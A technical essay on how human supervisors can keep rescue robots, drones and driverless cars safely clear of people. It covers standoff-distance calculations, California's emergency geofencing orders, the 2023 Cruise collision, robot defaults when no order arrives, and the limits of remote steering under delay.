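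A standoff distance based on average times would be too short. According to Pilz, engineers measuring a machine's stopping time for ISO 13855 take the highest of ten measurements. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* likewise calls for worst-case processing times. For a walking robot, whose stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its stride, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses the worst time measured and adds the robot's speed to the person's. If the same rule is applied to the operator's response time, no distance would be long enough for the NASA pilots who worked without the assistant, because most of them never responded to the failing battery.

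The automatic stop therefore has to protect the swimmer by itself. A supervisor can increase the distance, or stop the craft early because of something its software doesn't recognize, such as a swimmer waving it away. But the designer shouldn't rely on the supervisor's stop when setting the minimum distance.

An automatic stop works only if the craft detects the swimmer, and detectors miss people in water. The supervisor may then be the only one who can stop the craft. If the craft slows to 1.6 metres per second, it can stop within 17 metres even if the order takes 4.5 seconds, because it travels less far during the delay and while braking. A designer can limit the craft's speed much more easily than improve the supervisor's reactions, so the craft should slow down wherever there may be people its sensors could miss.

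Speeding up increases the distance needed to stop. ISO's formula includes a term for a machine that may still be accelerating when the danger appears. If the craft in the example were gaining 0.5 metres per second every second, the automatic stop would need about 19 metres instead of 17. The supervisor's stop would need about 57 metres, because the craft would reach more than 5 metres per second before it began to brake.

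On land, the person's movement can matter more than the robot's. This example assumes that the driverless car is moving at 1.4 metres per second, brakes at 3 metres per second squared and keeps a half-metre margin. If a pedestrian walks towards it at ISO's 1.6 metres per second, an automatic stop after half a second needs about 3 metres, and the pedestrian covers half of that distance. If the stop depends on a supervisor who takes ten seconds to respond, it needs about 32 metres, so a supervisor can't protect anyone from a moving car in a crowded street, even at walking pace.

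### From a stopping distance to a standoff distance

In the example, the craft has to detect the swimmer at 17 metres to stop 3 metres away. A standoff order sets this final gap. If the supervisor orders a 10-metre standoff, that distance replaces the 3-metre margin. The craft then has to detect the swimmer at about 24 metres if it stops automatically, or 38 metres if it waits for the supervisor.

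Some orders will therefore arrive too late to obey. A craft travelling towards the swimmer at full speed from 20 metres away will stop about 8 metres from them even if it brakes immediately. Its software should reply with the standoff distance the craft can achieve, so that the supervisor can order it to turn aside or warn the swimmer.

To obey a standoff order, the craft has to keep measuring its distance from the swimmer and back away as the gap closes. Stopping isn't enough, because a swimmer drifting at 0.5 metres per second towards a stopped craft crosses a 3-metre gap in six seconds. If a river current carries the craft and swimmer along together, only their movement relative to each other matters. The gap can also close in still water, because wind usually pushes a high hull more than a swimmer's head.

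The designer also has to decide which part of the robot to measure from. If a 10-metre boat measures from a satellite antenna in the middle of its deck, its bow is 5 metres nearer the swimmer than the display shows, and that error alone is larger than the margin in the example.

### Hazards that reach beyond the robot

A robot can hurt someone without touching them. When a machine has several danger zones, ISO 13855 requires a separate distance for each, and the largest one applies. The same method suits rescue robots, but the standard offers little help with their hazards because it excludes noise, ejected material and falling machinery. According to ISO, the robot standard does not cover noise emission either.

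A drone may lose power and fall. From a height of 30 metres, flying at 5 metres per second, it would reach the ground in about 2.5 seconds and land about 12 metres further on, ignoring air resistance. The supervisor should keep the drone to one side of the casualty, further to the side the higher and faster it flies, and should not let it fly towards the casualty.

Downwash, the air that a drone pushes down to stay up, is strongest directly underneath. A standard textbook estimate of the air's speed at the propellers is:

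*speed = √(weight ÷ (2 × air density × total propeller area))*

For a 10-kilogram drone with four propellers, each 40 centimetres across, this gives about 9 metres per second. In theory, the air reaches twice that speed, which is gale force, a little lower down. It then slows as it mixes with the surrounding air, by an amount that depends on height, wind and the surface below. The calculation is therefore only a starting point, and the operator should measure the wind at the height of a casualty's face with the drone carrying its heaviest load. If a flotation device makes the drone 20% heavier, the downwash becomes about 10% faster, which may matter to a tired swimmer already breathing in spray.

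Noise spreads much further. In the open, the sound from a small source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a drone that moves from 10 metres away to 40 becomes about 12 decibels quieter. Rescuers listening for someone under rubble may want it even further away, or on the ground. An order to withdraw for two minutes and return would let them listen without losing the drone for good.

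A boat's propeller remains dangerous after the hull has stopped. ISO measures response time until the risk has been reduced as intended, which may happen before or after the machine stops moving. For a boat near a swimmer, the response time ends when the propeller stops turning. If the boat needs its propeller to hold position, the propeller won't stop while the boat stays there, so the standoff distance has to be large enough to keep a swimmer clear of the blades for that whole time.

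A boat's wake also keeps moving after the boat stops, and it can hit a swimmer in the face. Braking harder won't prevent this, so the boat has to slow down well before it reaches the swimmer.

### What the order has to contain

The order "keep away" leaves the robot too much to decide. The table lists the parts of a complete standoff order, using the rescue craft as an example.

| Part | Example | What can go wrong without it |
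|---|---|---|
| Protected person or area | The swimmer in the orange jacket, wherever they drift | The craft guards an empty patch of water |
| Distance | 30 metres from the nearest part of the hull | Supervisor and software measure from different points |
| Hold or withdraw | Hold; back away if the gap closes | The craft leaves when the supervisor wanted it to wait nearby |
| Duration | Ask again at 14:20 | The order lapses early or remains after everyone has gone |
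| If the link fails | Keep the limit in force | The craft resumes its old route |
| Who may release it | The lifeboat's commander | Someone who can't see the swimmer sends the craft in |

Whether the standoff distance is measured from a person or from a fixed area matters most when the person is moving. A swimmer drifting at 0.5 metres per second from the centre of a fixed circle with a 30-metre radius leaves it after one minute. A limit that follows the swimmer avoids this, but it works only while the craft can track them. If the craft loses sight of the swimmer, the software should keep enlarging the protected area to cover everywhere they could have reached from their last known position.

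A fixed area works better when there are many people, or when the robot can't tell them apart. At a road accident, police may want driverless cars out of an entire block, whoever is in it. People at the scene can also see whether a car has crossed a street boundary, which they can't do with a 30-metre circle set in the car's software.

An order to withdraw needs a direction or a destination as well as a distance. In a river 40 metres wide, a craft can't pass a swimmer in the middle while staying 30 metres away, so if it is upstream of the swimmer and its base is downstream, it has to wait upstream or go ashore. A craft backing away from one swimmer may be approaching another. Nobody should order a withdrawal while someone may be trapped under the robot.

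The duration is harder to settle. An order with no end can keep robots out of a street long after the ambulance has left, but one that expires can let a robot back in while paramedics are still working. For an order that protects a casualty, a review time is safer than an expiry time. At the review time, the robot stays where it is and the supervisor has to renew the order, change it or have it released.

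As with other movements, fewer people should be able to release the order than to give it, because releasing it lets the robot move towards the casualty. The supervisor should read the complete order back to whoever asked for it. This would take about ten seconds in the example: "Holding 30 metres from the swimmer, review at 14:20, lifeboat commander to release." The craft can start holding while they are still talking.

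### Approaching the space station

Spacecraft controllers put much more work into this before the robot gets near people. In *NASA Mission Operations Directorate Preparations for the COTS Visiting Vehicles*, Shull and Peek describe the procedures for two uncrewed cargo craft, SpaceX's Dragon and Orbital Sciences' Cygnus, before either had reached the International Space Station.

Each company runs its craft from its own control centre during launch and early flight. At an agreed point in the approach, the operation becomes joint, and on the day of arrival overall authority passes to NASA's mission control in Houston. The craft must then pass a series of gates. Before each major engine burn or other event, the control centres check that the craft has met the conditions they agreed before launch. If both are satisfied, Houston gives a "GO" and the craft proceeds to the next gate.

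The commands for hold, retreat and abort, which ends the approach, are much like those a supervisor uses on Earth. The station's crew can send an abort and a few other commands themselves, and they have the final say during the last part of the approach and the capture, but they do not fly the craft by hand. Their screen shows live video overlaid with the craft's distance, closing speed, operating mode and communication status, and a corridor marking where it should be.

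At the end, the craft goes into free drift, meaning it stops controlling its own position. The crew then catch it with the station's robotic arm, so the only machine moving deliberately is under human control. A rescue craft could similarly cut its propellers before a swimmer takes hold of it.

NASA kept the space station crew's ability to intervene when SpaceX began building spacecraft to carry astronauts. NASA's *Astronaut David Saint-Jacques tests a SpaceX Crew Dragon command panel* (2019) shows a panel inside the station that the crew can use to monitor and command the arriving vehicle.

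The spacecraft acts by itself between gates but needs permission to continue at each one, so if the controllers are slow, the astronauts get more time. In the usual on-the-loop arrangement, a problem continues if the supervisor fails to notice it, so slow controllers would leave the astronauts less time.

A rescue craft heading for a drowning person has time to stop for approval once or twice, but not for a long series of checks. It might hold 30 metres from the swimmer while the supervisor looks at the video, then come closer only on a "go". Waiting for a "go" means that a slow supervisor can also endanger the swimmer by delaying help. The craft should send the first video early, so that the supervisor can decide while the craft is still on its way.

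NASA also planned to test the commands before anyone's safety depended on them. The first flights of Dragon and Cygnus included demonstrations of how each craft responded to commands from the ground and the crew, such as holds and retreats, and some of these came earlier in the mission. A drone crew can do the same by ordering a hold and a withdrawal just after take-off. If the drone fails to do either, it shouldn't go near a casualty.

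The preparation is harder to copy, because a fire department may first encounter a company's robot at the fire. Before each craft's first mission, controllers planned just under ten joint simulations of six to eight hours each, and about half of these rehearsed the approach. They also wrote rules for who had authority and how to respond to failures. Shull and Peek say that writing these rules helped expose disagreements between the teams while there was still time to settle them. The astronauts' advantage over the firefighters is probably due more to those months of preparation than to any particular command.

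### California's emergency geofences

A geofence is a boundary on a map that a vehicle's software treats as a limit. In California, police officers, emergency dispatchers and other first responders dealing with an emergency may now use one to order a company's whole fleet out of an area. The state's Vehicle Code, as published by FindLaw, calls this order an emergency geofencing message.

The message can identify the place by address, junction, coordinates or any other customary description. It must give an initial duration based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, which the official may extend. The company must direct its vehicles to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of receiving the message. This part of the law took effect on 1 July 2026 and applies to vehicles with no driver on board. Heavy goods vehicles are exempt from the law's requirements for a voice link and rescuer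 access to the controls, but not from the geofence.

The two-minute limit applies only to issuing the direction. The law sets no deadline for the last car to leave and does not require the company to confirm that it has. At 40 km/h, a car covers 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so one well outside the area when the official sends the message may be in the middle of it before the company sends it the direction. A geofence can keep later arrivals out of a closed street, but it is far too slow to stop a car rolling towards someone on the ground, so a rescuer there needs the voice link or the car's own controls.

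When the California DMV announced its regulations in April, it said that cars already inside an avoidance area must leave, that no others may enter, and that a company whose cars break the restriction may have its permit restricted or suspended. The regulations themselves are less strict. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department explains that it changed the definition of "avoidance area" after comments that the draft went further than the law. The definition now refers to the company's duty to issue the direction, so a company that sends the direction on time could argue that it has complied even if its cars fail to leave.

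Lawmakers also changed how the order ends. Under an earlier version of the bill, described in a California State Assembly analysis, the official had to tell the company as soon as practicable once the situation had cleared. Under the final law, the order expires after a set time unless it is extended. A street no longer stays closed because an official forgot to reopen it, but someone must now remember to extend the order if the emergency lasts longer than expected. Forgetting to extend it is the worse mistake, because paramedics may still be in the road. The company could reduce this risk by contacting the official a few minutes before the order expires, though the law doesn't require it to.

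Of the items in the table of order contents, the message covers the area, the duration and whether to leave or stay out. It doesn't have to specify which way the cars should go, what they should do if they can't get out, or what happens if a car loses its connection before the direction reaches it. An official can and probably should add a route, because twenty cars leaving by the street the ambulances are using would make things worse.

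Cities also need to set up the channel in advance, because a company has 30 business days to supply the necessary information after an official gives notice of wanting to use these messages. During the San Francisco blackout in December 2025, before the law took effect, the city had trouble reaching Waymo, and the mayor eventually phoned its chief executive. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, according to the California State Assembly.

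### How geofences have worked so far

No use of the emergency message appears to have been publicly reported between July and early December 2026. San Francisco's use of geofences for planned events gives some idea of what to expect.

The first came three days after the law took effect. More than 100,000 people went to the waterfront for the Fourth of July fireworks, and the city had a geofence in place to manage traffic. Several driverless cars still stalled in traffic lanes, and some reportedly ran out of battery, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. Tow trucks got stuck in the same congestion, and removing some of the cars took three to four hours.

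A car with a flat battery or a bus across its path cannot obey an order to withdraw. A fleet needs to leave while the roads are still open, so the order has to go out early and set a generous boundary. The city knew the date of the fireworks months ahead, but an official responding to a gas leak would have had no such warning. In Austin in March, about eight minutes passed between the first emergency call and the blocked ambulance, so a message in the first couple of minutes might have left enough time.

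Mayor Daniel Lurie afterwards asked the state to require companies to share live operational data with cities and to show through testing that their vehicles can handle large events. Live vehicle positions would be particularly useful with a geofence, because without them the official who sent the order has to rely on the company or send someone to check whether the street is clear.

For Fleet Week in October, San Francisco kept driverless taxis out of part of the northern waterfront from 10 am to 6 pm, Friday to Sunday. CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week* lists the boundaries street by street. Taxis and ride-hailing cars with human drivers could still enter. A geofence is easiest to enforce when the area and times are known in advance, so even a perfect weekend would be little evidence of how well one would work in an emergency.

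A regulator can impose a third kind of limit. In November, the DMV ordered Waymo to stop driving on California's freeways because of an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The order applies to freeways across the state and comes from the agency that issues the permits, so a firefighter at a crash could not impose or lift it.

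Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, also reports that the fines will apply to blockages of more than 30 minutes, under a law that takes effect in July 2028. Half an hour is a sensible limit for getting a tow truck through traffic, but it would not cover the car that blocked an ambulance in Austin for about three minutes.

### When the robot is the nearest help

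A standoff order protects a person only if they are safer with the robot further away. Sometimes the robot is the only thing that can reach them in time. If a lifeboat is 12 minutes away and an uncrewed craft with a rope is waiting 30 metres from a tiring swimmer, a supervisor who keeps the order in force may be choosing to let the swimmer drown. At sea, the legal duty to assist people in distress also limits how long a ship can stay clear.

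The separation formula helps here too, because most of the distance comes from speed. At 0.5 metres per second, the craft in the example can stop automatically if it detects the swimmer 4.25 metres away. With a supervisor who takes 4.5 seconds, it still needs only 8.25 metres. Covering 20 metres at that speed takes 40 seconds, or less if the swimmer is drifting towards the craft. Approaching this slowly removes most of the danger from the hull and takes only a small part of the 12 minutes.

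The propeller is the remaining hazard. In calm water, the craft could stop 8 metres away, switch off the propeller and let the swimmer drift the rest of the way to the rope, which would take about 16 seconds. If the swimmer is drifting away, the craft can float the rope towards them or go round to the other side at a safe distance. An unconscious swimmer can't hold a rope, so the supervisor has to weigh a closer approach against the time until a rescuer who can get into the water arrives.

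A driverless car that has stopped behind an injured motorcyclist on a fast road may be their only protection from other traffic. Ordering the car to withdraw would look cautious on the supervisor's map but would leave the motorcyclist exposed. Before moving the car, the supervisor should ask whoever is at the scene what it is protecting.

Delivering a radio or a flotation device by drone creates a similar conflict, because it brings downwash and noise close to the person who needs help. Lowering the item on a line lets the drone stay higher. Dropping a flotation device upwind or upstream lets it drift the last few metres, but this works only if the person can grab it.

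The supervisor can release part of the order rather than cancel it all, for example by saying, "Approach to 8 metres at half a metre per second, float the rope, then hold." If the craft loses track of the swimmer on the way in, it stops and the old limit applies again. Because this sends a robot towards a casualty, someone with the power to release the order should approve it, unless no such person can be reached in time.

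Companies should decide before an emergency when a supervisor may order a robot to approach a person in danger. A supervisor who orders an approach that injures someone will have to explain that decision, while one who keeps the robot away can cite the standoff rule even if the person dies. Without written permission to approach when no other help will arrive in time, most supervisors will probably keep the robot where it is.

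## Choosing what the robot does when no order arrives

Until a supervisor has seen the alert and decided what to do, the robot follows its default, the action its designer chose for when no order arrives. The default determines what the robot does in the first seconds of almost any emergency, and may do so for the next hour if the link has failed. It also has to work when the robot has misread the scene, because that is often when the robot most needs an order.

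### Six defaults compared

Each of the common defaults protects people in some situations and hurts them in others.

| Default | A case where it protects | A case where it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze: stop all powered movement | A car has someone underneath it | A car stops across the street an ambulance needs |
| Hold position: use power to stay in place | A drone keeps a lost walker in view until a team arrives | A boat's propeller keeps turning as a swimmer drifts towards it |
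| Withdraw along the known path | A drone in a smoky building flies out through the doors it came in by | A tracked robot reverses over a firefighter who followed it in |
| Move out of the way | A car pulls over to let a fire engine pass | A car pulls over with someone underneath it |
| Land or surface | A drone with a failing battery comes down on an empty riverbank | An underwater robot comes up beneath a rescue boat |
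| Continue | A drone loses its link just before dropping a flotation device, and drops it anyway | A car drives on into a street where firefighters are working |

Letting a robot continue when no order arrives carries a real risk. In July 2026, the driverless taxi company Zoox recalled its software and strengthened its measures to keep cars away from active fire scenes, though it found no injuries (Zoox, 2026).

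Robots that freeze in place have also long caused problems. According to the California State Assembly, San Francisco's county transportation authority complained in January 2023 that driverless cars were making unplanned stops of minutes to hours in traffic lanes.

The defaults also differ in how much the robot has to get right. A car can freeze without knowing anything about its surroundings. To withdraw, it needs the path behind it to be as clear as it was on the way in. Moving out of the way is hardest, because the car has to know where everyone is, including anyone under it, and find a safe place to go. A robot that has just hit something may have lost that information.

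### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in central San Francisco against the pedestrian signal. She passed in front of a driverless Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her, threw her into the Cruise car's path and fled.

Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned, a legal one by Quinn Emanuel and a technical one by Exponent. The safety engineer Koopman (2024) merged their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Times in the table are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

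| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.9 s before | The Nissan hits the woman at about 35 km/h. |
| 0.78 s before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 metres ahead of it. |
| 0.25 s before | The Cruise car's software sends commands to brake and steer right. |
| 0 s | The front bumper hits her at 30 km/h. |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 s | The car stops. |
| 1.83 s | The car starts moving again, with her underneath. |
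| 3.8 s | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement. |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car's video and sound. |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers a stop. |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). |

Cruise designed its software to choose whether a car should stay still or pull over after a collision. According to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the choice depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe the collision seemed.

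The software had lost track of the woman as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this did not affect the car's response. After a collision, the software treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible person. However, she was so low and close to the bumper that the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore wrongly located her at the side of the car, rated the collision as less severe and ordered a pull-over instead of an emergency stop.

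Even then the car did not need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over was supposed to end. But its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so it kept driving to find a place to stop. It could have continued for up to 100 feet. Her feet and lower legs were in a side camera's view the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them.

The car stopped early because its fault-monitoring software detected that one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. This check was crude and unrelated to finding people, but it didn't depend on the mistaken estimate of where she was.

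Koopman criticises the term "minimal risk condition", the goal of the pull-over. The industry defines it as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, but such a state does not necessarily pose the lowest risk to a person on the ground. Koopman also suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise cars stranded in traffic may have encouraged a design that moved so quickly. California now requires companies to describe how their cars reach a minimal risk condition but, according to the California State Assembly, not how the cars check for people underneath.

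Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems and wrote an update that it said would have kept the car still. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. At Cruise's estimated rate, a fleet could have about one to six such collisions over that distance.

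### What the remote staff knew

Within seconds of the impact, the car sent a three-second video of it to Cruise's remote assistants, who were contractors in Arizona. They then connected to live video and sound. According to a Cruise employee's notes from interviews with them about a week later, one assistant had seen the woman thrown onto the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps", while another saw that the car was already pulling over.

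The notes are weak evidence for Koopman's conclusion that the remote team seemed to know about the dragging almost at once. The bumps could have been the wheel running over her, and someone who sees a car pull over may not realise that a person is under it. Quinn Emanuel could not check, because one of these contractors declined an interview and the other didn't reply. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation never established exactly what the team saw.

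There is better evidence about what the remote staff did. Cruise told California regulators that the remote staff were connected while the car was moving, but that it moved autonomously and they gave input only after it had stopped. A bystander's call reached emergency dispatchers about two minutes after the collision, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever called them. Rescuers arrived after eight minutes and asked the remote staff, through the car, to keep it where it was.

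### Whether supervision could have prevented it

No remote supervisor could have prevented the first impact, because the car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds beforehand, as the woman landed in its lane. Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an attentive one would have felt the impact and found out what had happened before driving on.

The dragging lasted seven seconds, while the supervisor in the earlier driverless-car example needed nine, including two to notice the alert. If a supervisor that fast had connected to the Cruise car five seconds after the impact, the order to stop would have reached it about 14 seconds after the impact. The car had come to rest by 8.8 seconds. Even if it had dragged her the full 100 feet at the highest speed it reached, it would have finished after about 11 seconds.

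A supervisor watching only this car would have done a little better, because they would have spent no time noticing it or connecting to it. Their order would have arrived after about seven and a half seconds, when the car was already slowing down.

Supervision could have helped if the car had needed permission to move again after the impact. It stopped for a twentieth of a second. If it had stayed still by default until someone released it, the remote staff's five-second connection time would have been short enough, because nothing would have got worse while they looked. Koopman similarly recommends a brief wait for remote assistance after any collision, regardless of public pressure to clear the road.

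The person giving permission can still be wrong. On the morning after the collision, a Cruise vice-president showed the full video to an adviser to the mayor and, by her own account, did not notice that the car had dragged the woman. The internet connection was poor, but she did not face the time pressure of a supervisor whose car is blocking a road. After a collision, a remote supervisor should not release a car just because they see nobody in the video. They need a clear view of the ground under the car, or confirmation from someone at the scene who has looked there.

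In May 2025, a person on an electric scooter hit an empty Zoox taxi at a San Francisco junction and fell beside it. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the taxi began to move, then stopped without touching the rider again. The rider had minor injuries. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes the fault, which in rare cases could make a stopped or very slow car set off after losing track of someone lying right beside it.

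Zoox argued that the fault posed no risk at higher speeds, partly because a separate system detects impacts and alerts its remote staff. A separate detector is valuable for the same reason as the wheel check in the Cruise car. But an alert alone would not have helped the woman in San Francisco, because the Cruise car moved before anyone could have responded, so the detector should also stop the car from moving.

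### When the link fails

A robot can only infer that its link is lost when messages stop arriving, so the designer has to choose how long it waits before treating the link as lost. If the wait is too short, a brief dropout under a bridge will leave a car stationary in traffic, but if the wait is too long, the robot will carry on without supervision it may need.

The rescue craft in the earlier separation calculation needed an extra 3.5 metres of distance for every second of delay. If it relies on its supervisor to spot swimmers that its sensors miss, waiting five seconds to confirm that the link is lost adds 17.5 metres. It would do better to slow down as soon as messages stop, then check whether the link is lost.

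The default can change the longer the robot goes without an order. A search drone might slow down after one second and hold position after five. After three minutes it might fly home, unless it has found someone and no rescuer has arrived. Any standoff order stays in force throughout, so the route home has to go around the casualty.

When the link returns, it can also deliver orders that are no longer safe. Suppose a supervisor tells a robot to back up two metres just as the connection drops. The order arrives 40 seconds later, when a paramedic is kneeling behind the robot. Every order to move should therefore carry the time the supervisor sent it, and the robot should discard it if it is more than a few seconds old. Late orders to stop or keep away are usually still worth obeying.

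While the link is down, the supervisor has to tell rescuers by telephone or radio what the robot will do next. "It will hover for three minutes, then leave to the north" is useful to a helicopter pilot. The supervisor can say this only if the robot's default behavior is simple enough to remember and doesn't vary with details that only the robot can detect.

### What the ship code requires

IMO's code for autonomous ships has detailed rules on defaults. Every autonomous ship should have an operational envelope, a description of what it can do and under what limits. If the ship leaves the envelope, it should enter a fallback state, and the code sets several conditions for that state:

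- The designers define it beforehand, including what triggers it, how the ship enters it and how the ship gets out again.
- Someone can test all of this.
- A risk assessment shows that it prevents the ship's condition from getting worse and does not increase the threat to people, other ships, infrastructure or the sea.
- The ship can notify its crew and remote operators when it enters the state and while it remains there.
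- If the risk assessment calls for it, more than one independent fallback state is available at any time during normal operation.

If the ship goes beyond even its fallback states, contingency plans take over.

Independence is the hardest of these conditions to meet. Holding position with the propellers and creeping away from a swimmer are not independent fallback states, because one engine failure removes both. Dropping anchor doesn't depend on the engine, but it is no help in deep water. Under the code, designers should also consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, such as a power cut that takes out both the mobile network and the remote centre.

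Under the code, a single failure should not reduce the connection's capacity, and a ship should have measures for dealing with disconnection, including a fallback state "when necessary". A lost link therefore doesn't automatically put the ship into that state. This is sensible in mid-ocean, where a ship that can navigate by itself may be safest continuing. Near a swimmer, the company should decide in advance that losing the link is enough to trigger the fallback state.

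The requirement to notify is least effective when a lost link triggers the fallback, because the ship may be unable to tell its remote operators. The operators should assume that a silent ship has entered its fallback state, and should warn nearby vessels.

The code leaves the choice of fallback state to the designer and the national authority. Its conditions might not have prevented the Cruise collision. Cruise had also defined more than one response in advance, but its software chose the wrong one because it had located the woman incorrectly. A designer following the code should test each fallback state with both correct and false information about the person's position.

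### What the robot must establish before it moves

The following procedure draws on the failures above, because neither the recall notices nor the ship code gives a step-by-step test for a robot that has stopped near someone. It is for a car, which can safely stay still more easily than a boat or drone can.

1. **Contact.** Has the car touched anyone, or could it have? An impact signal, a wheel that slips for no known reason or a person who disappears from tracking within a few metres all count as possible contact. If there is any such sign, the car stays still until a person releases it.
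2. **Entrapment.** Where is everyone the car has recently detected nearby? It may rule out entrapment only if its sensors show each of them clear of its body, wheels and intended path. Detecting nobody in a blind spot is no evidence that the spot is empty.
3. **Blocked access.** Is the car keeping rescuers from someone, or is it somewhere dangerous, such as a railway crossing? If not, it has no urgent reason to move. If it is, and the first two checks are clear, it moves slowly by the shortest safe route and stops at the first unexplained resistance.

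The Cruise car would have failed the first check because its software had registered a collision with something it was treating as a possible person. The Waymo in Austin had apparently touched nobody, so it could have gone on to the third check. There, the ambulance would have been a reason to move, but the car would still have needed a route out.

When the car can't tell whether a person is trapped underneath, it should assume that someone is. Suppose that dragging someone is 50 times as bad as blocking the street for a few minutes. Moving then makes sense only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 2%. If an ambulance behind the car is carrying a dying patient, blocking the street might be ten times as bad, which raises the limit to 20%. These weights are only illustrative, and a car that has just lost track of a person can't estimate the chance reliably. A supervisor or rescuer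 can get someone to look, which lowers the chance to almost nothing if they see nobody there.

While it waits, the car should keep its brakes on and alert the supervisor, who calls the emergency services even if unsure that anyone is hurt. The rule will also stop cars that have hit a kerb or a rubbish bag. Most of those stops should be short if the link is working and remote staff connect as fast as Cruise's did. If the link is down, the car stays where it is until someone at the scene has checked underneath and either releases it or drives it away.

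For a boat, staying still may mean stopping the propeller and drifting. A drone can't freeze in the air, so it has to stay clear of the person and keep enough battery to land elsewhere.

The designer also has to allow for emergencies in which staying still is almost certain to kill someone. If a train is approaching a car on a crossing and nobody can answer in time, the car should move even if someone might be underneath, because the train would probably kill that person anyway. The company should keep such exceptions few and write them down before the car goes on the road. A general permission to move whenever staying still seems dangerous would let the car act on the same mistaken reading of its surroundings that made it stop.

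## Deciding when manual control is feasible

A car waiting for permission to move may eventually have to move, for instance to let an ambulance past. If no rescuer is free to drive it, someone will probably suggest that the remote supervisor do so, even though the supervisor would be steering by a delayed picture and each command would take effect after a further delay.

### Six conditions to check in order

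| Condition | How to check it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Low, steady latency | The display shows the delay in both directions and its recent peaks | Send single requests instead of steering |
| A view that shows the person | The casualty, the nearest part of the robot and the gap between them are all in sight | Keep still and ask someone at the scene to look |
| Enough time to take over | The robot can hold safely until the supervisor understands the scene | Leave the robot's default in charge |
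| A trained operator | The supervisor has practised on this kind of robot, with this much delay | Pass control to someone who has |
| A stable robot | It balances, hovers or holds its position by itself | Don't steer it remotely |
| A safe result if the link drops | The robot could stop anywhere along the planned movement without making things worse | Leave the movement to a rescuer at the robot |

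All six conditions have to hold at once. The link comes first because the supervisor needs it to check the view. A company can settle training and stability before the robot goes out, which leaves four to check in an emergency.

### Why delay makes steering harder

A driver in a car sees it respond to the steering wheel almost immediately and stops turning when it points the right way. Because a remote driver sees the response late, they turn too far, then overshoot in the other direction when they try to correct.

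A simple model shows how quickly this gets worse. Suppose the operator steers the robot back towards its intended line, and does so faster the further away it appears to be:

*rate of change of the error now = −k × the error T seconds ago*

Here k is how strongly the operator corrects, and T is the total delay, including the operator's reaction time. The robot returns to its line without overshooting only if k × T is below about 0.37. If k × T is above about 1.57, each swing is wider than the last.

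With a total delay of half a second, k can be as high as 0.74 per second, which would remove about half of an error in one second if there were no delay. With a delay of 3.5 seconds, the limit falls to about 0.1 per second, which would remove only a tenth. An operator who kept correcting at the faster rate would lose control.

When the picture is delayed, operators can compensate by steering more gently, driving more slowly, or making one movement and then stopping until the picture catches up. *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1963) measured how delay lengthened a simple task with a remote manipulator. *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965) tested simple and complex tasks and found that most operators adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy without prompting.

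Ferrell's manipulator could move in only two directions and grip. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the work with an arm that copied the movements of the operator's arm and hand. NASA paid for the study because a signal to the Moon and back through a relay satellite takes five to six seconds. Black ran one videotape through two recorders 26 inches apart, so the picture reached the operator 3.5 seconds late.

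Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg, each in an easier and a harder version. With the delay, the tasks took about ten times as long. All three moved and waited, although nobody had told them to. Each wait added slightly more than the delay itself, so roughly:

*time with delay = time without delay + number of waits × delay*

By this formula, a five-second job that needs 12 waits would take about 47 seconds with Black's delay. The waits were concentrated in the final positioning, where the work needed the most precision. Almost every movement near a casualty needs similar precision.

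Moving and waiting works if everything stays still during the wait. Wooden blocks and a car with its brakes on stay still, but boats and swimmers drift. Black's operators had trouble keeping their own hands still, because breathing was enough to move the control. Black recommended a lock to hold the arm in place between movements. A remote driving station needs something similar, so that the robot holds its position whenever the operator lets go.

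Time pressure can push people out of the habit of moving and then pausing. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study of remote surgery, volunteers guided a robot arm along a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. They too began to move and pause, until the experimenters imposed a time limit and a set pace to prevent it. A supervisor with an ambulance waiting is under similar pressure and may try to steer continuously even when the delay is too long for it.

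### How much latency is too much

Shorter delays can also impair manual control. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to drive a simulated robot along a route with a joystick, delaying their commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100. As the delay grew, the participants drove more slowly and still strayed further from the route. The first statistically significant drop in both speed and accuracy came between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain recordings changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, and the researchers took this as a sign of extra mental effort.

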